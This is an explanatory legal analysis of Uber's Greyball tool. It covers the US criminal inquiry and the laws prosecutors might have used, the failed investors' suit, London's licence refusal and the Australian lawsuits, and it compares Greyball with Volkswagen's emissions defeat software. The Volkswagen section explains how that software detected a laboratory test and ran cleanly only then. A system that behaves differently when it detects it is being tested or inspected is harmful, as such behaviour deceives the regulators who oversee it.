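Bloomberg reported in late April 2017 that federal authorities were looking into Greyball, but it did not call the inquiry criminal. On 4 May, Reuters cited an unnamed source who confirmed that it was, in a story Fortune published as *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017). A second unnamed source said that a grand jury in Northern California had subpoenaed documents about how the tool worked and where Uber had used it.

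A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence in secret and decides whether to charge someone. Its subpoena shows only that prosecutors suspected a crime. The sources told Reuters that the inquiry was at an early stage, and it was unclear which law Uber might have broken.

Portland then confirmed on the record that the US Attorney for the Northern District of California had notified it that Uber was the subject of "a federal inquiry", and said it was cooperating. The US Attorney's office is in San Francisco, and Uber's headquarters were in the same district. The subpoena covered where Uber had used the tool, so prosecutors were probably interested in more than the two weeks in Portland.

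### What Uber told its shareholders

Uber had to describe its legal risks in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares in May 2019. Uber (2019) wrote that it was the subject of Justice Department criminal inquiries into "a broad range of matters", including its handling of a 2016 data breach. It added that "various government authorities" were looking into other subjects, including Greyball, which it described as a way to restrict the cars that enforcement officials could see in the app.

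So at least one authority was still investigating Greyball two years after the subpoena. Uber did not say whether it was the Justice Department, a state or a foreign regulator. Uber also left Greyball out of its list of significant legal proceedings, which included a criminal case in Copenhagen and a new class action in Australia. It apparently did not expect the inquiry to cost enough to matter to investors.

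Uber described the tool much more plainly in its prospectus than in its first statement in March 2017, which focused on fraudsters and violent opponents. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the company had a strong reason to be direct.

In its annual report for 2019, Uber repeated much of this passage but dropped the reference to Greyball. It still mentioned inquiries into "alleged deceptive business practices and fraud", a phrase broad enough to include the tool. The change suggests that the inquiry had ended or become less important, though Uber did not say it had closed. In the same report, Uber announced the end of a different inquiry, into suspected payments to police in Indonesia and other improper payments abroad. The Justice Department's Fraud Section had told Uber in December 2019 that it would take no action over those payments. Uber would have had good reason to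 report a similar notice about Greyball, but prosecutors don't have to send one.

Federal prosecutors also faced a time limit. They generally have five years to bring a charge, so the deadline for the refused rides in Portland passed in December 2019. They could have had longer if Uber had agreed to an extension, or if they could prove a conspiracy that continued after 2014. Even counted from March 2017, when Uber was still using the tool abroad, the five years would have ended in March 2022.

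### Other federal cases involving Uber

The same US Attorney's office pursued other matters involving Uber, and their results are easily mistaken for an outcome of the Greyball inquiry. In December 2017, a letter from its prosecutors became public in a lawsuit by Waymo, Google's self-driving car affiliate, accusing Uber of stealing trade secrets. In the letter, prosecutors passed on a former Uber security employee's allegations about how the company gathered competitors' secrets and hid its communications. The letter is evidence that prosecutors were investigating Uber, but it does not show what they had concluded about Greyball.

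Uber did settle with the office in 2022. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* resolved the criminal investigation into the conduct described in an attached statement of facts, which concerned the 2016 data breach. The agreement did not bind other parts of the Justice Department, or any state or local authority.

Later that year a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, who had announced the ban on using Greyball against regulators, but his case was also about the breach. He had concealed it from the Federal Trade Commission while the agency was investigating Uber's data security. According to the Justice Department, the jury found him guilty of obstruction of justice and of hiding a federal felony he knew others had committed.

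### Was it computer fraud?

The New York Times consulted outside lawyers for its original article, and they were unsure whether Greyball was legal. According to Giga.law's *Legal Experts Question Uber's Use of 'Greyball' Software* (2017), Peter Henning, a law professor at Wayne State University who also wrote for the Times, thought that Greyball might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or be intentional obstruction of justice, depending on local laws.

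The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. Its broadest provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors would have had to identify a computer, or part of one, that Uber had no right to access. Uber controlled the servers that held the accounts and the tags, so it could hardly have accessed them without authorisation. The official's phone was not Uber's, but he had installed the app himself, and the app was supposed to display whatever map Uber sent it.

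A prosecutor could answer that the official had agreed to share his location so that Uber could send him a car, not so that it could work out where he was employed. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had access to a licence-plate database for his job but searched it in return for money. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because liability depends on whether a person may enter that part of a computer, not on why he does so. Likewise, if an official had let the app read his location, Uber's reason for reading it would not make the access unauthorised. The case would be stronger if Uber had taken data from parts of the phone that the official had closed to the app, but the published accounts of Greyball do not describe this.

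*Van Buren* came four years after the subpoena, but prosecutors in San Francisco already faced much the same obstacle. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Oregon, had held in *United States v. Nosal* (2012) that people don't violate the Act by misusing information they are allowed to see. Other appeals courts, including the one that covers Boston, had read the Act more broadly, so prosecutors might have had a better chance in those regions before 2021.

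Under the broader reading, which would treat breaking a company's terms of service as hacking, an inspector who booked a ride in breach of Uber's terms might also have been guilty of hacking. Congress exempted authorised investigations by law enforcement agencies, which would probably have protected a police officer, but it is less certain that the exemption would have covered a taxi inspector.

Uber's other ways of finding officials don't help prosecutors much either. Its staff could examine payment card details because customers had entered them in the app. They also searched social media, and the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that reading public web pages is probably not access "without authorization". Reuters noted, in the story Fortune published, that Uber may have checked users' cards and profiles more extensively than its terms suggested. That is not hacking,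 though it could support a civil complaint about privacy or deceptive business practices.

The Act also forbids sending code that intentionally damages a computer, and it defines damage to include impairing the "integrity" of information. With ghost cars, Uber sent its own false information to its own app and, as far as is known, altered nothing else on the official's phone. That arguably impaired the integrity of information on the phone, but if false content alone counted as damage, anyone who posted a false timetable online might be guilty of computer crime.

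### Did Uber obstruct justice?

Most federal obstruction offences require interference with a federal court, a federal agency or Congress. They are narrower than the everyday meaning of obstruction, which includes hiding cars from an inspector. The table lists the main laws a prosecutor might have considered.

| Federal law | What it covers | Would it cover deceiving a Portland inspector? |
|---|---|---|
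| 18 U.S.C. § 1503 | Federal court cases | Only if Uber meant to obstruct a pending case |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1505 | Federal agency proceedings and inquiries by Congress | No |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c) | Evidence for official proceedings, mainly federal ones | Only if Uber meant to affect such a proceeding |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1519 | Falsified or destroyed records in federal matters | No |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1511 | State and local criminal law enforcement | No, because it applies only to illegal gambling |
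| 18 U.S.C. § 371 | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | No, because the inspector worked for a city |

The jury convicted Sullivan under section 1505 because he had obstructed the Federal Trade Commission, a federal agency, during an investigation. Section 371 also lets prosecutors charge people who conspire to hamper a federal agency by deceit, even if they take no money from it. Uber would have been in much greater legal danger if Greyball had targeted federal inspectors in the same way.

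The only federal proceeding in Portland began when Uber moved the city's lawsuit to federal court on 9 December 2014. Uber kept refusing rides to tagged accounts until 19 December, so for ten days it was deceiving employees of its opponent in a federal case while the city was asking the judge to stop the service. Section 1503 can apply to civil cases, so this is the best argument for federal obstruction.

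The obstruction argument is still weak. In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), the Supreme Court required a close connection between the defendant's conduct and the court case. It held that lying to an FBI agent was not enough when nobody could be sure the agent would testify. Prosecutors would have had to show that Uber hid its cars to influence the judge, but its lawyers said it wanted to protect its drivers from fines. The lawsuit was also about whether the taxi rules applied to Uber, not whether Uber was operating in Portland, which it had announced publicly. The city even used an inspector's cancelled rides as evidence.

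*Fischer v. United States* (2024) would also complicate a charge under section 1512(c). The Supreme Court held that the section's broadest clause covers only conduct that impairs the availability or integrity of things used in an official proceeding, such as records. By refusing the inspector a ride, Uber stopped him from creating evidence but did not destroy any he already had. A prosecutor might argue that this made evidence unavailable, though that stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

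Prosecutors would also have had to prove that Uber's employees acted "corruptly", which generally means that they knew they were doing wrong. Uber's lawyers reportedly approved the tool, which would have helped the defence if the lawyers had known that staff were using it on inspectors.

### Could deceiving a regulator be wire fraud?

Wire fraud seems more promising in one respect, because it doesn't require a federal victim. Prosecutors must prove that someone used electronic communications across state lines in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Greyball clearly used deception, and signals between a phone in Portland and Uber's servers could easily have crossed a state line, but it is harder to identify the property that the scheme was meant to obtain.

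In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), prosecutors charged a Louisiana lawyer, Carl Cleveland, with mail fraud for helping to hide the true owners of a video poker business that was applying for state licences. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a licence is not property while the state still holds it, and that the state's power to decide who may run video poker machines is regulatory. Courts interpret wire fraud in the same way as mail fraud, and Portland's power to decide who could carry passengers was much like Louisiana's power over video poker. Uber's position was even better than Cleveland's in one respect, because he had lied to obtain a licence and Uber was operating openly without one.

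A prosecutor could point instead to the inspectors' wages, since the city was paying them to wait for cars that did not exist. *Kelly v. United States* (2020) rules this out. Officials in New Jersey had closed access lanes to the George Washington Bridge to punish a local mayor, and claimed to be conducting a traffic study. Prosecutors argued that the scheme had cost the bridge's owner money, including extra pay for toll collectors. The Court unanimously overturned the convictions because the officials had not set out to take that money or labour, and the cost was only a by-product of their plan. Uber likewise wanted the inspectors to fail and gained nothing from their wages.

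The fines are a better candidate, because avoiding them was the purpose of the scheme. If all 29 refused requests had led to fines, Uber would have owed $43,500 at the city's original rate of $1,500, or $290,000 at the later rate of $10,000. In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld the wire fraud convictions of smugglers who had evaded Canadian taxes on liquor, reasoning that a government's right to collect taxes owed to it is property.

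But those smugglers owed the tax as soon as they brought the liquor into Canada. Uber would have owed a fine only after an inspector caught a driver and the city decided to impose one. Uber would also have disputed the fine, arguing that the taxi rules did not apply to it. A court could treat a penalty the city had already imposed as property, but the chance to impose one looks more like the regulatory power in *Cleveland*.

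The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Lew* (1989) that mail fraud requires an intent to obtain money or property from the person deceived. It overturned the convictions of an immigration lawyer who had lied to the government while collecting fees from his clients. Uber's fares were property, and it earned more of them by keeping its drivers on the road, but they came from passengers who received real rides, not from the officials it deceived. Taxi companies lost fares to Uber, but Greyball did not deceive them in Portland, as far as the city's findings show.

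This argument was more open when the grand jury issued its subpoena than it is now. The Supreme Court did not decide *Kelly* until May 2020, and an appeals court had upheld the bridge officials' wire fraud convictions as late as November 2018. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Court also rejected the theory that depriving someone of information valuable to an economic decision is enough for wire fraud, so prosecutors can no longer charge Uber with that crime on the ground that it deprived the city of information about Uber's cars.

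### State obstruction law

Henning was right that the answer depends on local law, because federal law mostly leaves obstruction of city officials to the states. Oregon makes it a crime to intentionally hinder the administration of law "by means of intimidation, force, physical or economic interference or obstacle". The statute does not mention deception, and Uber had not threatened or touched anyone, so a prosecutor would have had to argue that ghost cars were an "obstacle", or that refusing an inspector a paid ride was economic interference.

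Another Oregon law makes the prosecutor's task harder. The offence of hindering prosecution expressly includes obstruction by "force, intimidation or deception", which suggests that lawmakers would have named deception in the general obstruction law if they had meant to cover it. Hindering prosecution applies only to helping someone who has committed a felony, and driving without a taxi permit was not a felony. The general obstruction law also excludes obstruction of unlawful government action, so Uber could have relied on that exception if a court had agreed that the city had no right to apply its taxi rules.

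Even a good case would probably have come too late. The general offence is a misdemeanour, and Oregon normally allows two years to charge one. That period ended in December 2016, about three months before the New York Times revealed Greyball, so Uber's secrecy may have protected it from a state prosecution.

Nevada's law is broader and applies to anyone who wilfully hinders, delays or obstructs a public officer in carrying out official duties. Showing an inspector a map of fake cars could cause such a delay. The Times's unnamed sources said Uber used Greyball in Las Vegas, but a prosecutor would need evidence that the company had deceived a particular official there.

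Many states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a set of criminal laws drafted by legal scholars. Its obstruction offense excludes people who avoid complying with the law "without affirmative interference with governmental functions". A driver who stays home when he hears inspectors are out is only avoiding them. Uber did more than that when it identified individual officials and sent them false information. But the Code also requires force, physical interference, a breach of official duty or some other unlawful act, so active deception is not automatically a crime. For cities, a specific ban on blocking inspectors, like the one Portland adopted in 2018, is much more useful than a general obstruction law.

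### The investors' suit

A retirement fund for firefighters in Irving, Texas, sued Uber and Travis Kalanick for securities fraud under California law, on behalf of itself and other investors. The fund had bought an interest in Uber's shares through a partnership in February 2016. It argued that Uber had concealed illegal practices, including Greyball, and so had sold its shares for more than they were worth.

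The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit in May 2021. Gould (2021) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Irving Firemen's Relief & Retirement Fund v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* that the fund had not adequately alleged "loss causation". This normally requires an investor to show that the deception raised the share price and that the price fell when the truth came out. The fund argued that it had lost money simply by paying too much, but the judges did not accept this as enough.

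Uber's value had fallen by about 30 per cent. Some investors put it at $68 billion in mid-2016, and an offer led by the Japanese company SoftBank in November 2017 implied $48 billion. The fund linked the fall to more than 60 alleged misstatements and at least eight scandals, which also included sexual harassment, the Waymo lawsuit and the data breach. Gould found that the fund had not connected the fall to any one of them.

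The fund had submitted a chart showing how investment funds valued their Uber shares between October 2016 and February 2018. The chart was especially unhelpful to the fund's claim about Greyball, because every investment fund in it had kept or raised its valuation after the news broke. The fund replied that markets sometimes react late. Gould agreed that the reaction did not have to be immediate, but thought the valuations were too inconsistent to support the claim.

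This doesn't prove that Greyball was harmless to investors. Uber's shares did not yet trade publicly, so there was no daily price from which to measure the market's reaction. The Times article also appeared within weeks of the harassment allegations and the Waymo lawsuit, which makes its separate effect very hard to measure. But investors may have cared little, since they already knew that Uber defied local rules. As long as Greyball stayed secret, it could have made the company more valuable by keeping drivers working.

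The appeals court did not decide whether Uber had misled anyone. The lower court had also found the alleged misstatements inadequate, and Goodwin's *Ninth Circuit Cases to Watch*, a law firm's summary of pending appeals, explains part of that court's reasoning. The fund had tried to connect Uber's statements about its growth to a warning about risks to its reputation. The judge thought this would make every company that gives such a warning liable to investors for anything that later damaged its reputation.

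The ruling would not have prevented a criminal case. Private investors seeking damages must prove loss causation, but prosecutors can charge securities fraud without showing that anyone lost money. They would still have had to prove that Uber knowingly deceived investors about something important. Uber's 2019 prospectus did mention government inquiries into its "disclosures to certain investors", but it did not connect them to Greyball.

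## How did London's regulator and the Australian courts deal with Greyball?

In September 2017, Transport for London (TfL), the city's taxi regulator, refused to renew Uber's London licence, partly because of Greyball, although it had no evidence that Uber had used the tool to evade officials in London. TfL did not need a criminal law that fitted Greyball, as American prosecutors did, or proof that the tool had cost it money, as Uber's investors did. Uber later accepted that the refusal was justified. In Australia, taxi drivers and licence owners sued for damages, and Uber paid A$271.8 million to settle their case without admitting liability.

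### The "fit and proper" test

Uber was licensed in London, unlike in Portland in 2014. Transport for London (TfL) gave its local subsidiary, Uber London, a five-year licence in May 2012. Under the Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998, the operator that takes the booking, the driver and the car all need separate licences. By March 2018, 43,408 of the 114,054 people with a private hire driver's licence drove for Uber, according to TfL's skeleton argument, a written outline of its case for the court. An inspector who booked one of them could not fine the driver simply for carrying a passenger, so Uber had much less reason to hide its cars than in Portland.

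TfL can license an operator only if it is satisfied that the operator is a "fit and proper person". English judges have deliberately avoided defining the phrase tightly. In a case TfL cited, Lord Bingham ruled that a licensing authority must have a good reason to find an applicant unfit, but can rely on anything that a reasonable and fair-minded decision-maker, acting in good faith, could properly take into account.

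In Uber London's *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018), Uber's lawyers wrote that the court had to decide whether the company was honest and whether the court could trust it to run its business competently and lawfully. They did not argue for a narrower test, but they pointed out that the case against Uber did not rest on breaches of its licence conditions or of the 1998 Act. That was a fair point, but under this test an operator can lose its licence without breaking any of the rules attached to it.

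### From a newspaper article to a refusal

Uber applied to renew its licence on 28 February 2017, three days before the New York Times revealed Greyball. Uber's first reply to TfL, in March, was uninformative, and TfL heard nothing more about the tool for over seven weeks. On 16 May TfL wrote again with five specific questions. Ten days later it gave Uber a four-month licence instead of a five-year one. On the information it had, TfL considered Uber fit and proper, but it wanted more time to look into Greyball and Uber's contradictory accounts of how it accepted bookings.

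Uber's American parent company had hired the law firm Jenner & Block to investigate. On 30 June the firm told TfL that it had found no evidence that Uber had used Greyball, or any other method, to impede enforcement in London. It named the five people it had interviewed but did not report what they said. TfL then looked into what senior people at Uber London had known about Greyball's use abroad.

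The answers came slowly. On 4 August Jenner & Block wrote that a "Person C" had taken part in 2015 discussions about using Greyball in ways that could have impeded enforcement outside Britain. Person C was Jo Bertram, who ran Uber in northern Europe and had been its named representative on the February application. On 27 August the firm wrote that Rob van der Woude, a tax manager who had just stepped down as a director of Uber London, was also a director of Uber companies in places where staff might have misused Greyball. The firm had not confirmed any misuse, and it still did not tell TfL which places it meant.

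Uber had meanwhile submitted a second application on 18 August, listing Bertram as a director. She resigned 12 days later. Helen Chapman, who was in charge of licensing at TfL, thought Bertram had left because of TfL's questions, and Uber did not seriously dispute this.

TfL refused the licence on 22 September, citing Greyball and two other main reasons. It found that Uber had given it false information in 2014 about how the company accepted bookings, and that Uber had shown a lack of corporate responsibility on matters such as reporting drivers' alleged crimes to the police. Because TfL gave several reasons, it is hard to tell how much Greyball mattered on its own.

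### Why conduct abroad counted in London

Uber's lawyers presented the Greyball ground as a complaint that Uber had not answered TfL's questions frankly. According to *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), a summary by the barristers' chambers Brick Court Chambers, TfL also relied on Uber companies' use of Greyball to evade regulators and police in other jurisdictions for which Uber London's directors were also responsible.

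Thomas Elvidge, Uber's manager for Britain and Ireland, addressed both complaints in his first witness statement for Uber London. He accepted that the company had not been open enough and that senior officers had known about possible misuse abroad. He objected only to a third criticism, that Uber had been "wholly reactive" in dealing with the problem. He agreed that some of the changes were reactions to the scandal, but did not think a company should be criticised for correcting its mistakes.

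TfL could consider events in other countries because of the link to the directors. When TfL licenses a company, it relies on the people who run it. If a manager was willing to deceive the police in one country, TfL had reason to wonder how she would treat its own inspectors. TfL also depended on Uber for information about bookings that only Uber's systems recorded, so a manager's attitude to regulators mattered more than it would at a firm whose work inspectors could easily watch.

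Uber London did not control the app, which came from other companies in the group that could change it without asking Uber London. In December 2017 TfL wrote that it could not judge Uber London's fitness by the company's own staff alone when the company was "under the influence or control of those outside of it". Uber's lawyers agreed that the court could consider what other Uber companies had done, provided it affected or threatened to affect the London business.

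A critic of TfL could still call this guilt by association, since Jenner & Block found that Bertram had not tagged anyone or told anyone else to do so. That objection has some force against the part of the case based on foreign conduct, but much less against the complaint about openness, because Uber London itself had sent TfL inadequate answers.

### Was Greyball used in Britain?

Uber used Greyball in Britain but maintained that it had never used it against officials there. On 1 November 2017, Elvidge sent TfL his first letter about the tool in his own name. In it, he gave a breakdown of every tag that Jenner & Block had found in different parts of the country, including London. The firm considered none of them illegitimate. Elvidge told the court that, before the Times article, he had never come across any suggestion that Uber might use the tool to evade regulators in Britain or Ireland.

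TfL did not dispute this finding. The investigation behind it was less independent than Portland's audit, because Uber's parent company had chosen the investigators and even Uber London had not seen what the witnesses said. Unlike Portland, TfL also does not seem to have compared bookings made by its own officers with other inspections. But Uber's denial is probably true, because its London drivers were licensed and nobody has produced an email or a witness to contradict it.

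### Jo Bertram's emails

The same letter of 1 November disclosed emails that Bertram had sent and received about Greyball. The most damaging was her November 2015 remark about being "more aggressive" with Greyball against the police. She was responding to a report claiming that officers in another country had twisted a driver's arm to make him log in to the app. Jenner & Block wrote that the 2015 discussions concerned UberPOP, a service that used private individuals driving their own cars, and that staff had complained of entrapment by competitors as well as heavy-handed policing.

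In February 2018 Elvidge told the court that Bertram's sentence could reasonably be read as approving, at least in principle, the use of Greyball against over-aggressive police. Chapman answered that this was the only reasonable reading. Two months later, in *Third Witness Statement of Thomas Elvidge* (2018), Elvidge agreed with her "on the face of the words used".

This was awkward because Jenner & Block had found no evidence that Bertram authorised such a use. To reconcile the two, Elvidge suggested that Uber might already have had methods for these situations, in which case nobody had been asking for her approval. One of the emails had an attachment called "Tactic: How to handle when regulators target drivers", which two employees in Italy had written and Uber kept on its intranet. Elvidge said he had never seen it until Jenner & Block gave it to him.

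Elvidge's explanation helps Bertram but makes Uber look worse, because it means staff could follow a standing procedure without a senior manager's permission. Like Gore-Coty's email, the attachment casts doubt on Uber's suggestion to Portland that no playbook existed. It also shows that employees in Italy, which the Times had removed from its list of places, were writing advice on dealing with regulators. But the title alone does not show that the advice included Greyball or that anyone in Italy followed it.

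Besides Bertram, the emails had gone to three people who still worked for Uber London in June 2018. Its head of policy, Andrew Byrne, and its communications lead, Harry Porter, denied having known what Greyball was. The legal director, Matthew Wilson, had known that the group had techniques for dealing with people who misused the app, possibly including employees of regulators. Uber said that nobody had asked him for advice on using them and that he had given none. His knowledge of the techniques is well short of proof that he approved their use on officials.

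TfL also asked whether Uber had told the authorities in the countries concerned. In February 2018 the company said it would notify the police in three of four foreign jurisdictions that week, and would make any appropriate report in the fourth after an outside investigation finished. Elvidge wrote in April that Uber had taken these steps, but he did not name the four jurisdictions.

He also attributed the slow replies of the previous summer to the parent company's lawyers, who were managing the issue worldwide during a Justice Department inquiry. He said they worried about breaching restrictions connected with that inquiry and accidentally giving up the confidentiality of legal advice. He wrote that Uber London had wanted to disclose more. His account is plausible, and it supports TfL's view that people outside the London company controlled what it told its regulator.

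### What Uber changed

On 7 April 2017 Uber put Sullivan's ban into a written policy, and anyone who broke it could be fired. By April 2018 Uber had switched off Greyball altogether, including for its ordinary uses, but it was still removing old tags from accounts more than a year after announcing the ban.

Uber also offered to accept a licence condition requiring a policy against using Greyball to evade regulators or police in any country. This went further than Portland's ordinance, which could only forbid such conduct in that city. TfL had no power over Uber's business in Belgium or Denmark, but it could refuse to trust Uber in London unless the company made a promise that covered those countries.

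Other changes concerned who controlled Uber London. The company appointed three independent directors, including a new chair, Laurel Powers-Freeling, who had served on the governing body of the Bank of England. In February 2018 it adopted the Compliance Protocol, an agreement with the rest of the group that required the parent company to tell Uber London in good time about anything that might affect its licence. Uber London's directors could also take a concern to a regulator without the parent's agreement, and could decide for themselves whether to tell the parent. If the protocol had existed in 2017, they could have answered TfL's questions without leaving the decision to lawyers in America.

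TfL was not fully convinced. As far as it could tell, Bertram was the only senior person to have left the London company. It was also troubled by Ripley, the "kill switch" that Uber had used to lock its computers during raids abroad. TfL had asked whether the group had other systems that could help it evade regulators, but Elvidge's letter of 1 November 2017 did not mention Ripley. TfL learned about it in January 2018, around the time Bloomberg reported it.

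Elvidge said that he had probably assumed Uber could lock a lost or stolen laptop, but that it had not occurred to him that anyone would use such a tool against investigators. Uber had checked and found that there had never been a raid in Britain. He may well have been telling the truth, but his ignorance was a problem because TfL had asked the London company about the whole group, and its most senior manager could not give a complete answer.

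### The court's decision in June 2018

The law let Uber keep operating while it appealed, so the refusal never took its cars off London's streets. The company at first attacked the decision in public and ran a petition that collected almost a million signatures. By the time the case reached Westminster Magistrates' Court, Uber had apologised for that response and no longer defended its past conduct.

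On appeal, the court heard the application afresh and asked whether TfL's refusal was wrong on the evidence now available, even if it had been right at the time. Uber could therefore concede that it had been unfit in September 2017 and argue that it had since reformed.

TfL cited a case on whether past misconduct still counts. Three London casinos had lost their licences for breaking gaming laws, and their owners then sold the casinos to buyers who replaced the entire management. The judges held that the earlier misconduct remained relevant, but that a court should also consider whether the same people still owned and ran the company and whether it now meant to behave differently. Uber had a weaker claim to a fresh start than the casinos, because its owners were largely the same and most of its senior London staff had stayed.

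Uber asked for an 18-month licence instead of the usual five-year one. TfL took a neutral position on the licence and tested Uber's evidence, according to Local Government Lawyer's *London cabbies fail in High Court challenge to grant of 15-month licence*. The hearing lasted a day and a half, Fortune (2018) reported.

On 26 June the Chief Magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, found that Uber was now fit and proper and gave it a 15-month licence with strict monitoring and other conditions. She criticised its earlier "gung-ho" attitude, which she summed up as "grow the business come what may", the Croydon Guardian reported. She said Uber had tried to whip up public outcry over TfL's refusal. She ordered the company to pay TfL's legal costs of £425,000, according to ITS International's *Uber granted 15-month trial to operate in London* (2018).

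The Mayor of London (2018), Sadiq Khan, said that the court had vindicated TfL and put Uber "on probation". Uber kept its business in London, but it lost its regional manager, had to admit serious mistakes publicly and came under much closer supervision. A group of taxi drivers thought the court had been too lenient and challenged the licence, but the High Court ruled against them in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (2019).

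According to Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020), TfL gave Uber a further two months in September 2019, then refused again to renew its licence on 25 November. Uber won its second appeal in September 2020. Gouriet and Holland, in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, write that the case concerned new breaches of licence conditions and regulations, which had seriously compromised public safety during the 15 months of probation. Uber had switched off Greyball and appointed new directors, but it was still not a reliably compliant operator, even if these breaches were of a different kind.

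### The Australian lawsuits

Taxi and hire-car drivers, operators and licence owners brought the Australian class action that Uber disclosed in its 2019 prospectus. They sued in the Supreme Court of Victoria, alleging that Uber had cost them money by launching UberX while it was unlawful, that it had conspired to harm them by doing so, and that it had used Greyball to stop officials from enforcing the law.

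Greyball could support such a claim, because hiding cars from inspectors would suggest that Uber knew the authorities considered its service illegal. It could also help explain the taxi industry's losses, if inspectors would otherwise have shut UberX down or made it much smaller. This second argument would be hard to prove, because Uber could answer that it would have paid the fines and kept operating, as it promised to do in Portland.

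The class action ended without a ruling on these questions. Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million, and the court approved the settlement in December 2024. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid a long trial or the risk of a larger award. The payment covered the whole dispute over UberX, so it is not evidence of whether, or how often, Uber greyballed Australian officials.

Taxi Apps, the company behind the rival booking app GoCatch, took its own case to judgment and lost its conspiracy claim in *Taxi Apps v Uber* in 2025. In Australian law, a claimant who alleges a conspiracy to use unlawful means must show that the conspirators agreed to act unlawfully, intended to injure it and caused it loss. The intent requirement limits Greyball's value as evidence for a competitor. Emails about fooling inspectors can show that Uber wanted to escape enforcement, but a company can want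 that to protect its drivers and its own growth, without aiming to hurt any particular rival.

TfL could act on a few emails about other countries because they bore on whether it should trust Uber in future. It did not have to trace a loss to Greyball or prove whom Uber meant to harm. It could also keep asking questions while Uber waited for a licence, and Uber disclosed Bertram's emails less than six weeks after the refusal. But TfL could not compensate anyone, and Uber got its licence back once it persuaded the court that it had changed. Reform would not have answered the Australian claims, because appointing new directors and disabling the tool would not repay taxi owners for business they had lost years earlier.

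## How does targeting inspectors differ from detecting a test?

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on emissions tests. Its diesel cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road. Like Greyball, the software kept the authorities from seeing what ordinary customers got. But Volkswagen's software reacted to the test itself, no matter who was running it, while Greyball targeted particular people regardless of what they were doing. Regulators therefore need different methods to catch the two kinds of software.

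### How a Volkswagen recognised a test

In an emissions test, a laboratory puts the car on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn, and a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The American schedule for city driving takes about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. The schedule is public, so any laboratory can repeat the test and treat every manufacturer alike, but manufacturers also know exactly what the test will look like.

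In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the software in the cars' engine computers and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had traded online. When the engine started, the computer checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the fuel, oil and coolant. If these were within set limits, as they usually were, the engine began in its clean mode.

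After that, the computer kept comparing the distance the car had covered with the time elapsed. It stored pairs of curves showing the least and most distance a car following a known test could have covered at each moment. A driver who joins a motorway soon gets too far ahead of the city test's schedule, and one stuck in traffic falls too far behind. Once the car was outside every pair of curves, the computer switched to the dirtier mode. Later versions had ten pairs. For three of them, the computer also ruled out a test if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, since a car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered.

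The computer assumed the car was being tested until its readings ruled that out. If it wrongly assumed a test, emissions only stayed low for longer, but if it missed a real one, the car could fail. General Motors had used a cruder version in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories at the time tested cars with the air conditioning off, so a car with it on was not being tested. When a driver turned it on, the engine burned a richer fuel mixture, which stopped the car from stalling but broke the carbon monoxide limit. General Motors had to pay an $11 million fine.

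Volkswagen's engineers could cut nitrogen oxides by recirculating exhaust gas through the engine, but this produced more soot, which filled up a filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the standard required 120,000. Running the engine in a dirtier mode on the road reduced wear on the filter. About 590,000 vehicles in the United States were affected, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

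### Recognising a person instead

| | Volkswagen's software | Greyball |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the change | Readings that fitted a known test, or ruled one out | A tag on somebody's account |
| Where the decision happened | In the car | Among Uber's staff and on its servers |
| Data needed | Speed, distance, time, temperature, steering | Information about people, such as their locations and payment cards |
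| What the authorities got | A real measurement of an engine in its clean mode | A false map or a refused ride |
| What remained afterwards | Code in every car | Uber's own records, and whatever officials had noted or filmed |
| Main law | The federal Clean Air Act | Local transport rules and general laws on fraud or obstruction |

Uber could not copy Volkswagen's cautious default, because treating everyone as an official until it could rule that out would have left it with no customers. It came close to that approach in Brussels, where it blocked all new users, but only for a limited operation. Normally Uber needed information about individual people, whereas Volkswagen did not need to know who owned the car or who was testing it.

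The laboratory's measurements of Volkswagens were accurate, but it was a mistake to assume that the engine would run the same way on the road. Greyball usually kept inspectors from getting a ride, so they had nothing to measure. That made it easier to suspect, because an inspector who keeps losing his rides may start asking questions, while a regulator has no reason to look further at a car that passes its test. On the first evening, Portland officials suspected that Uber was blocking them.

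Volkswagen's method was harder to notice but left much better evidence. Anyone with the right skills could study the software years later, without the company's permission. Contag and colleagues checked 926 firmware images and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. They could also trace how the device developed, since its comparison of time and distance first appeared in an image from May 2007. Uber, by contrast, could delete a tag from its own servers, and Portland had to subpoena the company to learn more.

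Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, called the test-recognition function an "acoustic condition" in its documents, which sounds like a setting for engine noise. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch wrote the code and Volkswagen then switched it on, but firmware cannot show which manager approved it. Uber's emails are better evidence of what its managers wanted, but they reveal less about how the software worked.

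### Why Greyball was not a "defeat device"

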